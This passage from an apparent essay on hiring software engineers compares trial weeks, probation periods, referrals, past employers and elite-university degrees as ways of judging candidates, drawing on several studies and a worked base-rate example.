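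A trial week is easy for someone who is unemployed and hard for almost everyone else. An engineer with a job has to use a week's holiday, and their contract may forbid paid work for another company. Someone on a work visa may not be allowed to do a trial week.

With a probation period, the employer hires the person properly but can dismiss them more easily in the first few months. The dismissed data engineer shows that this can work. After two weeks, the engineer's manager had noticed how little they produced and set up a video call. The manager asked them to keep their hands in view of the camera, so that they couldn't type, and then asked about Apache Airflow, a tool for scheduling data jobs that they claimed to have used for years. The engineer, who had passed the whole interview process, had no coherent answer.

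A candidate takes a much bigger risk than the employer here, because they may have resigned from a secure job. People with children, debts or a visa that depends on their employer have the most to lose, so some good candidates will stay in their current jobs.

### Referrals, past employers and universities

Employers can also rely on someone else's judgment of a candidate, and the best evidence for this is on referrals. Burks, Cowgill and colleagues (2015), in *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals*, studied nine large firms in call centres, trucking and high technology. Referred workers were much less likely to quit than others and about as productive on most measures, though those in high technology produced more patents. So a referral is a better guide to whether a person will stay than to how good they are.

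Referrals are a poor replacement for a coding test, especially for beginners, whose friends have rarely seen them work. In 2025, Freire preferred people who showed interest on their own, and two of the most promising candidates had sent a short LinkedIn message explaining why they wanted the job. An AI agent can now write such messages to hundreds of companies.

Another common shortcut is to look for well-known companies on the résumé, which doesn't help with beginners, who have no past employer. *Lessons from 3,000 technical interviews* (Lerner, interviewing.io, 2016) compared users' backgrounds with their scores in practice interviews. People who had worked at a top company or taken online programming courses scored higher, while having gone to an elite university made no clear difference. But top companies hire through the same kind of interview, so the higher scores don't show that their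 former employees are better engineers.

When hiring new graduates, employers often look at the university instead. Voss cites a finding by The Pragmatic Engineer that a growing share of new software engineers comes from elite schools. An analysis of 1,680 Anthropic engineers' résumés, reposted on besthub.dev, found that about a quarter of the engineers came from Stanford, Berkeley, MIT or Carnegie Mellon. Employers may value these degrees more now because AI has made almost everything else on a beginner's résumé easier to produce, but not made it much easier to get into Stanford.

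There is little evidence that the name of someone's university predicts their performance once they can code. In 2018 interviewing.io compared about a thousand college students and found no significant difference in interview scores between those at elite universities and the rest. The students had chosen to use a practice site, so those from less famous universities may have been unusually keen, and the site measured only interview performance. Schmidt and Hunter's review found a correlation of just 0.10 between years of education and job performance, though it didn't compare universities.

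Choosing candidates by university also favours those from rich families. Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023) found that children from the richest 1% of American families were more than twice as likely to attend one of a dozen top private universities as middle-class children with the same test scores.

Even if elite graduates were better engineers on average, most good engineers would have studied elsewhere. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new graduates went to elite universities, and 40% of them are good engineers, compared with 20% of the other 950. Each elite graduate is then twice as likely to be good, but an employer that interviews only those 50 misses 190 of the 210 good engineers.
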